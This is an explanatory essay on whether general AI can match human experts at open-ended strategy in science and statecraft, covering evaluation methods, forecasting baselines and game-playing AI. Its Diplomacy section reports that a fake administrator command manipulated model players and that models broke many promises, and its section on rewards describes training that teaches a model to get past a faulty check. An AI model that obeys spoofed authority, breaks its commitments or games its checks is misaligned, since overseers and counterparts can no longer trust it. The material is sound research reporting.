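# Whether human-level strategic reasoning in geopolitics and science is a realistic target for general AI systems

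## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The companies building the leading AI systems, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say that these systems will eventually solve hard, loosely defined problems at least as well as the best human experts. Most of the problems they name are scientific or medical, such as curing cancer, but some also speak of diplomacy and military strategy. All three companies are trying to build a general AI system, one that works across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program, which only plays chess. The industry usually calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

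### What the systems are

Today's general AI systems are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable internal numbers. Developers first train it on a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code, adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then tune it to answer, reason and act by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. On its own, the resulting model takes in text and returns text.

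An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools over many steps towards a goal. An agent asked why an experiment failed might open the data files, write and run a short program to look for errors, read the output and try again. The harness, which some writers call the "scaffold", is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools, a memory and sometimes helper agents. Any reported success therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model can do much better or worse with a different harness.

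### Set exercises and open-ended problems

An open-ended problem has no fixed list of moves, no agreed answer and no quick test of whether a solution is right. A set exercise can be just as hard, but it comes with a stated question and a way to mark the answer.

Predicting the shape into which a protein folds defeated researchers for fifty years, and a typical protein could in principle take some 10^300 shapes. But the problem was fairly well defined. Experimenters had already measured about 170,000 structures, which gave a program answers to learn from, and a regular competition tested new predictions. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a massive space of combinations to search, a clear objective to score against, and either plenty of data or a good simulator.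 Finding the cause of Alzheimer's disease lacks a clear objective, because choosing what to measure is a large part of the problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the disease is somehow related to a protein called beta-amyloid and that the details seem very complex.

Deciding how to treat a rising rival is an open-ended problem in diplomacy, unlike listing the states that have ratified a treaty. Amodei recalls that American policymakers twenty years ago expected free trade to make China more liberal as it grew richer, which did not happen. The policy took many years to fail, and no one can rerun those years to learn whether another policy would have done better.

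Medicine has both kinds of problem. A licensing exam question supplies the relevant findings and has one correct option. A doctor treating a frail patient with several illnesses has to decide what to ask, which tests are worth doing and when to stop treatment, and the right answer depends partly on what the patient wants. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, written in early 2025, drew the same contrast. It said researchers had mostly tested AI on discrete problems with known answers, while people often have to work out what the problem is and whether it has a solution.

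### From 1957 to DeepMind

The claim that machines will handle open-ended problems is almost as old as AI research. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to planning and logistics. He had written it with Allen Newell of the Rand Corporation, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon's announcement that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create".

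The modern claim was already complete in 1957, with no limit by field. Simon and Newell predicted that in a "visible future" the problems open to machines would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2020). Operations research had until then dealt mainly with well-structured problems. Simon and Newell thought that heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search, made it possible to tackle what they called "ill-structured problems", an early name for open-ended ones (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019).

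The speech also contained four predictions for the following ten years. The first was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, and another was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The mathematician Richard Bellman, also at Rand, wrote to the journal to object. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, where they summed up his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and responded to each charge in turn.

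Later versions of the claim also included social skills. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and "play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Office politics is a small-scale example of strategic reasoning, which means choosing actions when the result also depends on what other people believe and do. Much of the field then turned to building systems for single tasks. The term AGI became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue had strayed from the original goal.

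Hassabis's lecture describes DeepMind, founded in 2010, as a research lab "to build AGI", and a profile in The Times Magazine gives its mission as "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else." Its plan began with games. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and AlphaFold then predicted protein structures to within the width of an atom, work for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. Asked by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) how the plan was going, he said its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well".

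That is hard to dispute for games and proteins. But AlphaGo and AlphaFold were each built for one task, and both tasks meet the conditions Hassabis lists. The two systems are strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems that have a clear score, though "everything else" includes a great many problems without one.

### Amodei's geniuses and OpenAI's intern

Amodei has made the most ambitious recent statement of the claim. He uses "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects such systems to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to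 10 years, including the prevention of nearly all natural infectious disease and the elimination of most cancer.

The argument behind those numbers is about where progress in biology comes from. Amodei thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of it. He gives three reasons to think that cleverness is what limits the supply of these discoveries:

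- A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people more than once, which points to skill over luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, and took about another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- The successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, so money was not the main ingredient.

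He concludes that many more talented researchers might raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He calls this a guess, which seems a fair description. His examples are all discoveries that worked, and including equally clever people who found nothing might weaken his first point considerably. He also accepts that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would hold back even a country of geniuses.

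OpenAI's current statement is narrower, since it concerns research on AI itself, and it comes with measurements. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set both goals in October 2025.

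By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

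OpenAI chose the target, defined it and measured its own progress, so the announcement is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed, and counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could establish. The success rate therefore excludes work with no clear outcome, which limits what it shows about open-ended problems.

### Three claims that get run together

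In *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, Brian Buntz (2026) reports a story told by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A physicist who had been working on a problem for some time gave it to OpenAI's model and had a solution twelve hours later. Brockman says the physicist thought humanity might never have solved it, "and our AI solved it". That may be true, but a physicist chose the problem and recognised the answer. The episode can support any of three claims, depending on how one tells it.

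**AI helps experts.** People choose the problem and judge the result, and AI speeds up the work in between. Hassabis holds this position for the near term. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview by a Google colleague, he expects conjectures and hypotheses to come from human experts for the next decade or so, with AI tools making those experts perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, the systems might become "more like collaborators". He thinks that asking the right question is the hardest part of science and that current systems cannot do it at an expert's level. OpenAI's research intern also fits this position.

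**AI matches experts.** The claim is that an AI system will do as well as a good specialist given the same problem. Simon and Newell expected this across the whole range of human problems. Brockman expects it soon for almost any intellectual task that people do at a computer. In spring 2026 he said OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", but conceded that the models still fail at some very basic tasks. Hassabis also makes this claim, but about a later system. He defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and says that today's systems are not close.

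**AI works without experts.** The system also decides what is worth doing, and no expert has to check its work. Amodei comes closest to claiming this. He objects to treating AI as a tool for analysing data and describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, invents methods and tells human staff what to run, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. OpenAI's charter similarly refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's automated researcher, planned for 2028, falls somewhere between matching experts and working without them, since the company says it will work "under human supervision".

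Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another. A tool can save experts a lot of time even if it is far worse than they are overall, as a calculator does for engineers. A system that does as well as a doctor on a written case may still depend on a doctor to notice which facts belong in the write-up.

### What developers say about statecraft

Developers talk far more about science and medicine than about government or war. Hassabis lists health first among the benefits he most wants from his work, followed by energy, climate and the environment. OpenAI's September statement discusses government only as something that should oversee AI. Amodei is the exception, but he is much more cautious about government and war than about biology.

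In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat the 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies once sustained, though he does not think governments will or should hand economic policy over to an AI. He also imagines every dissident having access to a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He makes a more modest claim about courts, where he says AI could help experts and suggests that it work alongside judges. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy.

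His reason for that last remark is that conflict is adversarial and AI can help both sides, not that he doubts AI can be good at strategy. Amodei is much plainer about the ability itself in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine 50 million people "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", and warns that a government could use such a system as a "virtual Bismarck", an adviser on geopolitical strategy named after the chancellor who unified Germany. He thinks powerful AI would probably make diplomacy and military strategy substantially more effective. This is the clearest claim about statecraft from any of the three companies, and it appears in a list of dangers. It also has less support than the claims about science. Amodei's examples of fast AI progress are mathematics, coding, biology, finance, physics and various agent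 tasks, but not diplomacy.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, Buntz reports.

### The doubters

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, calls large language models "deeply flawed imitators" and would rather see more specialised systems like AlphaFold. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, because different problems call for different and sometimes conflicting abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a machine with a good exam score can do what a person with the same score can. Ben Recht, a computer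 scientist at Berkeley, thinks it doesn't much matter whether a system is generally intelligent, and that talk of imminent AGI distracts from what AI is already doing to society. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, told Science News that the benchmarks companies report "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world". Gopnik and Mitchell spoke in 2024 and Recht and Rein in early 2025, about much weaker models than those of late 2026.

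## What would count as human-level when there is no answer key?

It is easy to check whether an AI system is human-level at chess, because thousands of people have chess ratings and the system can earn one by playing them. No such ratings exist for ending civil wars or finding new theories of gravity. Anyone judging whether a system is human-level at that kind of work has to choose which people to compare it with, what to compare and how to run the test, and each choice can change the result.

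### Which humans, and compared on what

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. In foreign policy, the group could be the median desk officer in a foreign ministry, the best diplomat of a generation, or a whole ministry with its embassies, archives and lawyers. A government that wants AI to draft routine briefings only needs to compare it with the desk officer, but one that wants AI to replace its planning staff needs to compare it with the ministry, because that is what it would be giving up. Amodei refers to Nobel Prize winners and statesmen, which suggests a baseline of the best individuals. They are the hardest to measure because each has only a handful of big decisions on record.

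Evaluators also have to decide what to compare. Suppose a government asks an AI system and an ambassador to each write a memo on whether to offer a rival a truce. Evaluators could judge which memo has the better argument, score the probabilities in each memo for the rival's response, wait to see how the truce turns out, or check whether either memo contains a new idea. The ambassador might do better on some of these measures and worse on others, because a well-argued memo can rest on a wrong forecast and a bad plan can succeed by luck.

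The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, built by the Washington think tank CSIS with the data company Scale AI, gives models 400 short scenarios and records which of two or three options they recommend. In the two-option questions on escalation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models about 45%. A ministry would want to know this before using either model, but the benchmark has no correct options, so it can show which model is more hawkish but not which is the better strategist.

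### Scoring a forecast

Predictions are the easiest thing to score, provided people state them as probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a ceasefire an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question, so an average above 0.25 is worse than that.

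Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the analyst is well calibrated, the ceasefires she puts at 80% happen 80% of the time, and her average score on them is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Suppose one in ten of the countries on a watch list has a coup each year. A forecaster who says 10% for every country is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, but her forecasts don't show which countries are most at risk. Her score is low only because coups are rare, which is why Brier scores are mainly worth comparing between forecasters who answered the same questions.

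### How good are the experts?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. Over roughly two decades he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question offered three outcomes: more of something, less of it, or about the same. On average the experts did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Specialists were hardly better on their own region than well-informed outsiders. But experts who drew on many ideas did noticeably better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

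In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and gave 63,130 estimates in total. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most of the statements concerned current facts, and some were forecasts.

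When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. By the arithmetic above, those answers would score about 0.35 on average, while answering 57% would have scored about 0.25. The average Brier score over the whole survey was 0.280, and 68% of the officials did worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys, and they were even worse on forecasts.

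A program that always prints "50%" scores better on this measure than most national security officials, but this reflects the measure more than the program's ability. The officials were answering a quick survey, and Friedman presents the results as a test of their intuitions, not of considered analysis. He also cites a study that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat. The questions were different, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an institution's finished work can be underconfident even when its members' first guesses are overconfident. Claiming to match "national security experts" is therefore close to meaningless unless one specifies whether the comparison is with their first guesses or their institutions' finished work.

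Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, are at the top end of the human range and have become the usual comparison for AI forecasts. Medicine has firmer baselines than politics because researchers can often check a doctor's diagnosis against later tests.

### Asking experts to judge blind

The obvious test for work other than forecasts is to have experts compare the AI system's output with a person's without knowing which is which. This guards against prejudice for or against machines, but it works only if the experts can recognise good work.

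Scientists who review each other's papers agree only a little more than they would by chance. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. If both had picked papers at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. Reviewers of grant applications may agree even less. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about quality.

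Random disagreement among judges does not ruin blind comparison, because it averages out over enough papers, but a shared bias remains. If most judges are impressed by fluent, confident prose, a language model could win because of its writing, and adding more judges would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Marking can go wrong even when there is an answer key. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a 2026 preprint by Yale physicists and colleagues, who rechecked 250 AI answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained a real physics error. The rest involved faults such as ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and correct answers that graders had rejected. John Sous of Yale concludes that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard, but says it is "not clear yet" whether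 AI can run research from start to finish.

### Forecasts made before the event

A researcher could test a model's strategic judgement by giving it the files from July 1914 or October 1962 and asking what to do. Such tests seem easy to make, but they suffer from contamination, the presence of test answers, or of later events, in a model's training text or in what it can look up. Every language model's training text describes the end of the Cuban missile crisis many times over.

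Removing the test questions from the training text does not solve this, because a model may still recall the outcomes from news reports. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking a model with a later training cut-off whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. Restricting what a model can look up is not enough either. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which describes a system for proposing research ideas, limited searches to papers from before 1 January 2026 and used later papers as the targets. As a check, it gave each of five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained, but it still lists the models' memory as a limitation.

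The clean solution is to ask about events that have not happened yet, or at least ones that happened after the model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, using the Middle East war that began in February 2026. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only the news available at each moment, and asked 42 questions whose answers could be checked against later events. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signalling among many actors.

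Such a test is slow, and it favours questions that resolve soon and clearly, such as whether a port will close this month. Whether a war will leave a region more stable is a more important question, but it may take twenty years to answer, and people will still disagree. Li and colleagues concede that even for some of their own questions, the answer might be "not yet" instead of "no". Correctly forecasting what a rival will do is also only part of deciding how to respond.

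### Randomised trials

A randomised trial is the best design for comparing outcomes. Researchers assign cases to two groups at random, so that luck and prior ability even out, then treat the groups differently and compare the results. In a small trial within his survey, Friedman had a random subset of officials spend about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence before they answered. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others.

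That result also shows that the human baseline depends on training. Two minutes of reading measurably improved the humans' performance, so an AI system that narrowly beats untrained officials might lose to trained ones.

A ministry could use the same method to test an AI adviser by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its desks. This would show whether AI helps experts. Testing whether AI matches them would require some desks to run on AI alone, which few ministries would allow. The method fails for the largest decisions, because a country facing an invasion has only one war and therefore no control group. Such trials are much easier in medicine, where many patients have the same disease and doctors can record the outcomes.

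### Models that stop in the past

Researchers can also try to keep later discoveries from a model by training it only on text from before a chosen date. In a February 2026 conversation transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), Hassabis proposed this as the true test of AGI. He suggested "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that today's systems clearly could not and that one that could was still a few years away.

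The idea is attractive because physicists would recognise the right answer, and the model could not have copied it if all later text were kept out of its training data. That is difficult to do. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. The paper calls such models "contamination-free by construction", but this one contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could name New Deal laws. Likely sources include wrongly dated documents and old books with modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) found that catalogues sometimes date a journal by the year it was founded, so a volume from 1950 can pass as a text from 1890. One later physics textbook in the training data would spoil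 Hassabis's test, though a stray fact about postwar Germany would hardly matter.

Historical models are also weak. Levine and colleagues compared theirs with a model of the same design, trained on the modern web with the same amount of computing. The historical model did worse on average, even after they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Poor machine transcription of old pages is probably part of the reason. In their experiments, training on such text gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

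They have also tried an easier test: whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. So far it can write one-line programs and make small changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is far easier than discovering relativity. But a failure by a model of this size would be weak evidence about the strongest current systems, which developers cannot train on pre-1911 text alone because there is not enough of it.

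Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that more text would help. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanatory hypotheses. He points out that Einstein had almost no data against Newton, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. Zahavy accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's starting assumptions. The wording of the problem would therefore matter a great deal, because asking why a falling man feels no weight gives away much of the answer.

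Hassabis's test also sets an odd standard for "human-level", because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. A pass would be astonishing, but general relativity is a single discovery, so passing would not show how often the system could make another.

### Why 194 decisions?

Suppose a strategist makes the right call 60% of the time, in a kind of decision where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Telling the two apart takes about 194 independent decisions. The calculation uses the usual standards: a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when the strategist is really no different from the coin, and an 80% chance of detecting the 60% record if it is real. The formula is:

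n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two standards. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the gap in ability.

A short record is very weak evidence of skill. Someone who decides by coin flip has a 38% chance of getting at least six out of ten decisions right. Distinguishing a strategist who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time takes almost 390 decisions each if they face different cases. Large differences are much easier to detect, and about 20 decisions are enough to distinguish someone who is right 80% of the time from someone flipping a coin.

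The Correlates of War project, a standard academic source, counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Even if the same person had directed one side in all of them, that would be too few to identify one good strategist at the 60% level. Wars and crises also supply fewer independent decisions than they seem to, because the choices a government makes in one crisis share an opponent, a set of advisers and usually a theory of what the opponent wants. The 42 questions that Li and colleagues asked all concern eight days of the same war, so a model with a wrong idea of Iran's leaders could get many of them wrong for the same reason.

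The problem is just as bad for people. Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" is named after a man whose reputation as a war strategist rests on three victories, and someone with an even chance of winning each war would win all three one time in eight. Historians have better reasons to admire Bismarck than his record, because they can read what he was trying to do and why. But then they are judging the quality of his reasoning, and they can disagree about that.

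Researchers can get larger samples by testing smaller tasks, such as forecasting. Analysts can each make hundreds of forecasts a year, and scoring their probabilities gives more information than counting right and wrong calls. Researchers can also use simulated worlds, which they can replay as often as they like. A few hundred well-chosen forecasts could plausibly show that an AI system predicts events as well as a ministry's analysts do, but researchers could not observe it in enough real wars to show that it would lead a country through one as well as the best statesmen.

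### What the published definitions require

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind are unusually clear about which humans they compare AI systems with. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. But as Scientific American pointed out, they do not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human skill levels. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

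*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, specifies which tasks to test. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Specifying the tasks makes the definition much more usable, and its emphasis on memory reveals weaknesses that exam scores miss. But the tests mostly have known answers, and the human standard is modest. Most well-educated adults would make poor foreign ministers, so a system could score 100% and still be poor at that job.

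The standard in OpenAI's charter is economically valuable work. That might suit drug development, where a successful product has a price, but it suits statecraft poorly, because the most valuable result there may be preventing a war, which has no market price.

Hassabis sets the strictest standard, requiring consistency as well as the full range of human abilities. He told IISc that a model able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad should not fail at relatively simple problems. Consistency is a sensible requirement for strategy, where one absurd mistake can outweigh many good decisions, but it makes testing harder because rare mistakes only show up in large samples.

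A more basic difficulty with the percentiles in *Levels of AGI* is that someone would have to rank skilled diplomats before placing an AI system at their 90th percentile. Among the studies described here, Friedman's survey comes closest to such a ranking, but it ranks officials only by how well they guess.

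## Why is a game easier for a machine than an open-ended problem?

The rules of a game decide who won, so developers can use the result both to measure a program's skill and to train it millions of times a day. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and computer programming depends on the same kind of signal.

### How self-play works

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against itself. It starts with a neural network whose internal numbers are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of who will win, and at first both are worthless. Training then repeats a short cycle:

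1. The network plays both sides of a game, choosing moves according to its own probabilities.
2. The rules determine the winner.
3. An algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that turned out better than predicted become more likely and moves that turned out worse become less likely. It also brings the predictions closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The opponent improves as fast as the player, so the games stay at about the right difficulty, and no human has to supply an example. But the program needs a vast number of games, because it can learn very little from one result about which of several hundred moves was the mistake.

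### How reasoning models learn from an answer key

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. They learn in a similar way to game-playing systems, with an answer key in place of the rules. Their training signal, called a verifiable reward, comes from an automatic check. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for mathematics.

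In one common training method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, say eight. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right solutions score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm then makes the right solutions slightly more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result, even though nobody has graded the individual steps. If all eight solutions fail, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

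Checking each answer has to be quick. One of Yin and colleagues' training runs checked about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours, and that was for a small model. An expert who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about five working years.

The check also has to be reliable. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports smaller gains from this kind of training in code than in mathematics, and attributes this partly to limited tests that faulty programs can pass. Such errors matter more as problems get harder. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right and the check wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. About ten of every eleven rewarded answers will then be wrong, and training will mostly teach the model to get past the check. Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because a computer can verify them line by line.

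### A champion beaten at hidden information

Chess and Go differ from diplomacy because both players can see the whole board. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker.

Hidden information makes ordinary self-play unstable. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to play rock teaches its opponent to play paper, which in turn teaches the program to play scissors, and the two can cycle forever. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) damped these cycles in their Stratego program, Ataraxos, by penalising play that strays too far from random. They made large changes to the network under a strong penalty early in training, then smaller changes under a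 weaker one.

Ataraxos also has a second network, the belief network, trained to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces. It plays out its candidate moves against them, up to 40 turns ahead, and shifts its choice towards the moves with the best predicted results. This took a little over a second per move.

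In July 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while the program could not adapt to him. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that the work appeared in *Nature*'s issue of 1 October 2026 and that a full training run costs under $8,000. Training took 163 million games of self-play, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 45,000 years.

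MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* reports the hope that the system could one day help decision makers with real problems that involve hidden information. Sokota and colleagues limit their own claim to problems for which someone can build "fast, accurate simulators". That limit matters because the system's belief network learned to guess hidden pieces by having every guess checked against their true identities, which the simulator had on record. A foreign ministry that guesses what a rival is hiding may have to wait decades for the rival's archives to open before it can check, and they may never open.

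The belief network also makes its predictions as if the opponent played like Ataraxos. This does little harm in Stratego because a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and self-play can get close to it. Intelligence analysts call the same assumption about a foreign government "mirror-imaging" and regard it as a classic mistake.

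### Diplomacy, with and without training

The board game Diplomacy is closer to statecraft. Seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe. They negotiate in private, with no binding promises, and then reveal their orders at the same time. Self-play alone works less well here, because copies of one program can settle into conventions that human players do not share.

Meta's program Cicero (2022) therefore learned from records of human games as well. It predicted what the other players would do, chose its moves with a planning algorithm, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. Clubic notes that Meta presented it as human-level, not as better than the best specialists. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy,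 Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to its moves, not to the negotiation that made the game look like diplomacy.

Cicero was built only to play Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues wrote a harness that lets unmodified language models play the full game, including negotiation. It describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. They tested 13 models, each playing France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, though many of the differences were within the margin of error.

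The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. Models tended to leave their armies in place, so the researchers wrote more aggressive instructions, and Devstral-Small's record as France rose from 3 wins in 10 to 9 in 10. The researchers also tracked promises made by four models, which broke between 35% and 51% of them on average, according to an AI judge that agreed only moderately well with repeat judgements.

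No humans played, so these results don't compare the models with people. The opponents were also easy to manipulate in a way that no diplomat would be. In a separate experiment, a message posing as an administrator's command improved a hostile model's attitude to the sender 31% of the time, while ordinary lies did so 11% of the time. Playing Diplomacy without special training is a real advance in generality, but beating such opponents is weak evidence of negotiating skill.

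### Why did newer models run a company worse?

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) includes a human comparison. It tests 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of the revenue, and a newer technology brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides up a research budget. Sales of the old battery start to fall around the fourth year, and the new technology pays off only after several years of investment.

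Allen and McDonald changed the names in the simulation so that models could not recall published solutions. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally. They compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

Scores rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several models beat the student average. But the later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all scored below both the earlier models and the students.

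The newer models kept their money in the old battery, and GPT-5 cited "long lead times" as its reason for pausing research on the new technology. They made good profits but built almost no new business, and the simulation often "fired" them early for missing their targets. They still neglected the new technology when the researchers switched off the firing rule. Telling the models to focus on the new technology helped GPT-5 only slightly and made o3-mini perform much worse, because o3-mini overcommitted to it.

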